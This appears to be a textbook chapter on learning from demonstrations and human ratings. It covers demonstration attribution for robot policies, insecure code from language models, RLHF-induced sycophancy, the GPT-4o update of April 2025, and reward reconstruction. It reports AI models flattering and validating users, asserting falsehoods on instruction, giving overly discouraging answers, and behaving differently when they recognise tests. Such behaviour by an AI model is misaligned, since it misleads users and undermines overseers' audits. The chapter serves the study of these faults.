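When a trial reveals a failure, engineers can try to find the demonstrations that caused it. Dropping demonstrations with low returns, as Tripathi did, would not have helped with the recycling bin, because every demonstration had succeeded. Agia's method, CUPID, estimates how giving each demonstration slightly more weight in training would change the policy's expected return. Retraining the policy without each demonstration in turn would measure each one's effect directly but take far too long, so CUPID uses an approximation called an influence function.

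Training on a demonstrated action shifts the policy's parameters, which makes other actions more or less likely. The influence of a demonstrated action a in state s on an action a′ that the policy took in state s′ during a trial is

−∇log π(a′ | s′)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇ℓ(s, a)

π is the policy, ℓ is the training loss, and ∇ is the gradient, which shows how a quantity changes with each parameter. H contains the second derivatives of the total training loss and accounts for how strongly the rest of the data constrains the parameters. A positive result means the demonstrated action made the policy's action more likely.

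CUPID totals the influences of a whole demonstration on each whole trial. It adds the totals for successful trials, subtracts those for failed trials, and divides by the number of trials. If a demonstration has a total influence of 0.2 on a successful trial and 0.6 on a failed one, its score is (0.2 − 0.6) / 2 = −0.2, so removing it should improve the policy.

The robot slid the recycling bin and failed in every trial, so demonstrations of sliding tended to get the lowest scores. Policies trained on the data CUPID selected picked the bin up more often and succeeded in 84 to 88 per cent of trials. Chen and colleagues' demonstration filter could not have helped, because no trial had succeeded. Two measures that considered demonstration quality also failed. They rated demonstrations of picking up the bin lower because those varied more, and the resulting policies went back to sliding.

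Human quality ratings can also be a poor guide to which demonstrations to train on. On simulated tasks with rated demonstrations, a competing method kept more of the highly rated ones than CUPID did, but policies trained on CUPID's selection did as well or better. Quality still matters for some tasks. Combining CUPID with a quality measure gave the best results on the simulated tasks and improved a robot's success at tying a knot.

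CUPID needs only 25 trials on a real robot or 100 in simulation, but its estimates can be noisy with so few. It also counts every successful trial as good, so it would favour demonstrations that taught an arm to reach a shelf by sweeping past someone's face. An engineer could mark those trials as failures and use CUPID to look for the demonstrations that led to the movement, but this can't be done for a harm that never occurred in a trial.

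An engineer who removes demonstrations and retrains must also test the new policy. Agia ran 25 trials of each retrained policy on the real robot. If a policy fails three of 25 trials, its true failure rate could be as high as 28 per cent, and if it fails four, the rate could be as high as 33 per cent.

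## Language models trained on human answers and approval

A language model also starts as a cloned policy. In the first stage of training, it learns to predict the next fragment of text in a huge collection of human writing and computer code, so every page acts as a demonstration. Developers then adjust the model by reinforcement learning, partly with a reward learned from people's ratings. Human faults can enter at both stages, because the model can copy what people wrote and learn to produce whatever people approve of.

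### Code that works but is insecure

Programmers often write code that works but that an attacker can exploit. GitHub's Copilot, released in 2021, was an early programming assistant trained on public code. In *Asleep at the Keyboard* (2021), Pearce, Ahmad and colleagues gave Copilot 89 unfinished programs in which a naive completion could introduce a known security weakness. About 40 per cent of the 1,689 completed programs were vulnerable. The researchers had picked risky situations, so this is not the rate for everyday programming.

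They point out that such a model produces the likeliest completion, which may not be the best one. Suppose 60 per cent of programmers write a certain database query unsafely. A model that has learned this exactly and samples from its predictions will also write it unsafely 60 per cent of the time. If the assistant instead always shows the likeliest version, every user gets the unsafe query. A fault shared by only 40 per cent of programmers would disappear under that rule.

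The clearest evidence of copying came from changing the code around the gap. The task was to write a function that removes an email address from a database. The weakness was SQL injection, in which an attacker types database commands into a field meant for data.

| Change to the surrounding file | Vulnerable completions |
|---|---|
| None | 6 of 25 |
| A safe database function added | 0 of 18 |
| A vulnerable database function added | 17 of 18 |
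| Words misspelt throughout | 13 of 23 |
| Comment asks for code "in a secure manner" | 10 of 25 |

Careless code tends to appear near more careless code, so a model that predicts files well will add more of it to a file that already contains some. Asking the model for secure code didn't help, although the difference between 6 and 10 in 25 could easily be due to chance.

In *Newer and Bigger, but Safer*, Santos de Moura, Matuschek and colleagues (2026) measured the same fault in 32 models released between February 2024 and August 2026. Each model wrote 100 solutions to each of 119 tasks, for a total of 380,800 programs. The prompts never mentioned security, as is common in ordinary use. The researchers tested whether each program worked, then ran it on an input designed to exploit the weakness. Among the newest flagship models in the study, the share of programs that worked but were insecure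 ranged from 13 per cent for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to 28 per cent for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. Because 94 per cent of Gemini's programs worked, about three in ten of its working programs were insecure.

Almost every model failed on log injection. The programs wrote incoming messages to a log without removing line breaks, which lets an attacker add forged entries. The models also still followed the code they were given. In some Python tasks, the prompt imported an unsafe function for loading data files, and 80 per cent of the working programs tested for that weakness were insecure. In JavaScript, where the usual loader is safe by default, none of the working programs were insecure. Developers can use this tendency by putting safe functions in the prompt.

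Some of the faults are harder to explain as copying. The newest flagship models from Google, OpenAI and DeepSeek introduced a weakness that earlier versions had avoided, treating a user's search phrase as a regular expression, a pattern that an attacker can write to tie up the computer. Santos de Moura and colleagues leave open whether later training favours such constructions.

### From ratings to a reward

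The second stage is usually reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People see two answers to the same prompt and pick the better one. A reward model, itself a language model, learns from these choices to score answers, using the Bradley-Terry formula from the introduction. *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) compares this scoring to predicting a customer's star rating from the text of their review. Developers then train the language model to write answers that score highly, and can repeat the process with ratings of its new answers.

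A demonstration records what someone did in pursuit of a goal, while a rating records what someone thought of a machine's output. A model trained on ratings can surpass its raters because they can recognise a good answer without being able to write it. This depends on raters recognising the better answer, which they may fail to do. Someone asking for tax advice, for example, may not know which of two answers is correct, and may pick the one that sounds more confident or agrees with what they already believed.

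Despite this difference, in both kinds of data what people choose can differ from what they want and from what benefits them. A driver may want to arrive safely, choose to tailgate, and be better off keeping a longer distance. Someone who shows a chatbot a business plan may want honest advice, choose the answer that praises the plan, and be better off with the one that explains why it will lose money. The training data contain only the choice. Inferring what the person wants requires a correct model of how they choose, as with the short-sighted demonstrator, and even if the inference is correct, what they want may be bad for them.

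Researchers use the term "sycophancy" for the resulting flattery and excessive agreement. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* describes it as exploiting quirks in human evaluators to make answers look better without improving them.

Optimisation can turn a slight preference for flattery into a fixed habit. Suppose raters choose praise over criticism of a weak plan 60 per cent of the time. The reward for praise is then ln(0.6 / 0.4) = 0.405 higher, and a policy that only maximises reward will praise every weak plan, even though raters preferred criticism 40 per cent of the time. Developers usually limit this effect by adding a penalty for moving away from the starting model. With a penalty of strength 0.1, the best policy multiplies the starting odds of praise by exp(0.405 / 0.1), or about 58. A model that used to praise 10 per cent of weak plans would now praise 86 per cent.

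People can prefer answers that mislead them, as an experiment in *Calibrating LLM Explanations to Human Decisions with Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows. In the experiment, 1,819 people made 18,891 comparisons between explanations of whether a human or an AI had written a text. The researchers trained a reward model on these choices and used it to train a language model. In 550 new comparisons, people preferred the trained model's explanations to those of an ordinary model 62.2 per cent of the time. But the preferred explanations often pointed to signs of human authorship in texts that an AI had written.

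### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI released a model with this fault to hundreds of millions of ChatGPT users. It finished rolling out an update to GPT-4o, one of the models behind ChatGPT, on 25 April 2025 and began withdrawing the update three days later. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model not only flattered users but also validated their doubts, fuelled anger, urged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions.

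The update combined several changes, including fresher data and new ways of using memory. It also added a reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. Each change had looked beneficial when tested alone. OpenAI believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

A small change in weights can do this. Suppose the main signal scores a frank answer 1 point above a flattering one, and the thumbs signal scores the flattering answer 3 points above the frank one. With weights of 0.8 and 0.2, the frank answer wins by 0.2 points, but with weights of 0.7 and 0.3, the flattering answer wins by the same margin. These numbers are invented, and OpenAI's account gives no real ones. OpenAI calls its explanation an early assessment and describes no experiment that removed one change at a time, so it is unclear how much the thumbs signal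 contributed. An earlier, shorter account, OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributes the sycophancy to giving short-term feedback too much weight.

Before release, OpenAI ran offline tests of maths, coding, chat, personality and general usefulness, and the results generally looked good. It then gave the model to a small number of users, who seemed to like it. No test in the release process tracked sycophancy, although staff had been discussing the risk for some time. The safety tests that could block a release dealt mostly with harm by malicious users.

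The user trial was a weak check because its measures included the same thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings that had been added to training. A model trained to win approval should do well on a test of approval, whether or not its advice is good. Similarly, the feeding robot's reward passed its held-out comparisons because the test had the same gaps as the training data.

OpenAI also had experts talk to the model, in what it informally calls a "vibe check". Some of them said the model's behaviour felt slightly off. They did not name sycophancy, and some were more concerned about a change in tone and style. OpenAI had to decide whether to hold back the update because of these impressions, despite favourable numbers. It released the update because trial users had responded well, and later called this the wrong decision.

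The software developer Simon Willison thought OpenAI's biggest mistake in the episode was trusting automated tests and user trials over its testers. Before deciding whether to release the model, OpenAI could have asked the testers for examples of what felt wrong and built a test from them. It had some reason not to treat their unease as a veto, because vague unease about tone is probably common before a release, and blocking every update that prompted it would stop many good ones.

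After the release, OpenAI monitored use for two days. On Sunday 27 April it tried to reduce the flattery by changing the system prompt, the instructions that the model receives before each conversation. The full withdrawal began on Monday and took about 24 hours.

OpenAI then changed its release process. It said it would add tests for sycophancy and treat problems with personality, reliability, hallucination and deception as reasons to block a launch, even if the evidence was only testers' impressions or user trials looked good. It also planned to let volunteers try some models before release, announce even subtle updates, and give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction. Long-term satisfaction is a better measure of benefit than a rating given seconds after an answer, but people can stay satisfied with bad advice for a long time.

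OpenAI's Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave, already had a whole section on avoiding sycophancy, as Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at the company, noted (quoted in Fortune, 2025). But nobody had turned that section into a test that a model had to pass before release. GPT-4o's tendency toward sycophancy also outlasted the update. *OpenAI removes access to sycophancy-prone GPT-4o model* (Silberling, 2026) reports that GPT-4o was still the company's highest-scoring model for sycophancy when OpenAI removed it from ChatGPT in February 2026.

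### Testing for flattery before release

Some developers now publish results on sycophancy in system cards, documents that describe a model's tests and known faults. Anthropic uses Petri 2.0, an open-source tool in which one model plays the user in simulated conversations and another judges the transcripts. According to *Anthropic says Claude Opus 4.7 has a 92% honesty rate, less sycophancy* (2026), Petri scores each behaviour from 1 to 10 based on how often it occurs and how severe it is, with lower scores being better. Opus 4.7 scored about the same on sycophancy as earlier models from Anthropic and OpenAI, and noticeably better than Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok 4.20. But Anthropic's expert testers found that it tended to give in when users pushed back.

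A single score for both frequency and severity can hide important differences. If the score is an average over conversations, a 2 could mean that every conversation scored 2, or that eight in nine scored 1 and the ninth scored 10, perhaps because the model encouraged someone's delusion. As with Tripathi's returns, a developer would need the whole distribution to distinguish these cases.

Evaluators who test for flattery also need to test for the opposite fault, because a model could avoid flattery by criticising everything, just as a car could avoid collisions by never overtaking. In June 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 5 was markedly less sycophantic than Sonnet 4.6, but slightly more often gave "wet blanket" answers, which are too discouraging, dismissive or moralising.

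Pressure can come from the company deploying a model as well as from the user. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model with different safeguards, reports that Mythos 5.1 was less honest under pressure than other recent Claude models. It more often followed system prompts that told it to assert a falsehood it judged fairly harmless. Flattery often looks like a harmless falsehood, so a test that uses only pushback from users could miss flattery that results from a system prompt.

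These audits also rely on models behaving the same way in tests as in use. In the forum post *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) examines Anthropic's figures for Mythos 5.2. Investigators looked at the model's internal activity during audit conversations, and a judge scored how far recognising a test had shaped what the model did. The judge linked this recognition to a concrete choice in 43 per cent of the conversations, up from 35 per cent for Mythos 5.1. As cheema points out, the figures don't show how the behaviour changed or by how much.

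An audit could greatly understate sycophancy if a model flatters less in conversations that it treats as tests. Suppose it flatters in 2 per cent of those conversations and in 10 per cent of all others. If it treats 43 per cent of audit conversations as tests, the audit will find flattery in 6.6 per cent of conversations, compared with 10 per cent in use.

### Reconstructing the reward from the answers

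Auditors could also try to find out what reward a model has learned to pursue. *Cognitive models can reveal interpretable value trade-offs in language models* (2025) notes that the rewards behind current training are hard to interpret, and suggests examining them with IRL. The auditor treats the trained model's answers as demonstrations and infers a reward that would explain them.

Joselowitz, Majumdar and colleagues (2024), in *Insights from the Inverse*, tried this on two small language models, with 70 million and 410 million parameters. They used a known reward to train each model to write less toxic text. They then paired non-toxic outputs from the trained model with toxic ones from before training, and fitted a new reward that scored the non-toxic output in each pair higher by a margin. This is a version of Abbeel and Ng's method that uses the model's internal representation of the text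 as the features. Finally, they trained a fresh copy of the model with the reconstructed reward.

| Model size | Accuracy of reconstructed reward | Toxic output before RLHF | After RLHF on the original reward | After RLHF on the reconstructed reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70 million | 84.15% | 12.38% | 6.71% | 6.15% |
| 410 million | 88.52% | 23.65% | 22.16% | 22.29% |

Accuracy here is how well the reconstructed reward separated toxic from non-toxic sentences in a test set. When the original training had gone badly, accuracy for the smaller model fell to 50 per cent, no better than guessing. Joselowitz and colleagues therefore suggest using IRL to detect poor training, though low accuracy could also mean that the reconstruction had failed.

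A reconstructed reward can be highly accurate without matching the original. The reconstructed rewards recognised toxic text slightly better than the original reward did. An exact copy would have repeated the original's mistakes, which are what an auditor most needs to see. For example, if the original reward had wrongly penalised a dialect, a reconstruction without that fault would score higher on this test, and the auditor would miss the fault.

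The reconstruction is also ambiguous, like any reward inferred from behaviour. Joselowitz and colleagues kept a reward from each of 60 rounds of fitting, and eight of these rewards classified text about equally well. Some of the eight mainly penalised toxic sentences, while others mainly rewarded non-toxic ones. The researchers regard this variety as a strength because each reward is a plausible account of what people prefer. However, an auditor can't tell from these rewards which account the model was trained on.

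The auditor also has to choose which answers to compare. A reward fitted to pairs of toxic and non-toxic answers could give flattery almost any score. To detect a reward for flattery, the auditor needs pairs of answers that differ in how much they flatter, so someone would already have to suspect the fault, as with the idle player in Seaquest.

More recent methods try to reduce the ambiguity or make the reward easier to inspect. *Learning from Failures* (2025) focuses on pairs that the reconstructed reward ranks wrongly or scores almost equally, because many different rewards rank the easy pairs correctly. *IR$^3$* (2026) searches the reconstructed reward for features that encourage a model to exploit flaws in its training, and aims to repair them. According to the paper, auditors have so far made little use of IRL on models trained by RLHF.

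Developers can also use IRL to train a language model from demonstrations. The method in *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (2026) labels each demonstrated answer as preferred and the model's own answer as rejected, so nobody has to compare the two. The resulting reward model beat the baselines on RewardBench, a public test of reward models. But the labels are right only when the demonstrated answer is better than the model's. If a demonstrated program leaves line breaks in its log messages and the model's program removes them, the method labels the insecure program as preferred.

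### Faults that ratings and rules can remove

Developers who dropped ratings to avoid flattery and relied on imitation would keep many faults that ratings can remove. A model that only imitates the internet will reproduce its insults, for example, but further training can teach it to avoid them. In Joselowitz and colleagues' smaller model, training on the original reward almost halved the rate of toxic output, although the larger model improved only slightly. According to OpenAI, the main reward signal had also restrained GPT-4o's flattery until other changes weakened that signal.

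The code that language models write has also become safer. Santos de Moura and colleagues found that, among OpenAI's flagship models, the share of attempts that worked but were insecure fell from 30 per cent with GPT-4o to 13 per cent with GPT-5.6 Sol. The study does not separate the effects of ratings, better training data and other changes. The tasks are older than most of the models, so some models may have seen them in training.

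Written principles help by changing the question that raters answer. In the example of the weak business plan, raters who were asked which answer they liked chose praise 60 per cent of the time. If they were given a rule against flattery, 80 per cent might choose the criticism instead. With the same penalty as before, the model that started out praising 10 per cent of weak plans would then praise fewer than one in a million. The raters would also need to see good plans, or the model could learn to criticise those too.

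Ratings can remove only the faults that raters notice. An insult is obvious to most readers, but a missing step in an otherwise working program is not. For code, developers can reward a program for withstanding an attack, so that no rater has to spot the flaw. They can also train on secure examples. According to research cited by Santos de Moura and colleagues, this reduces the kinds of weakness those examples cover without making the code work less well.
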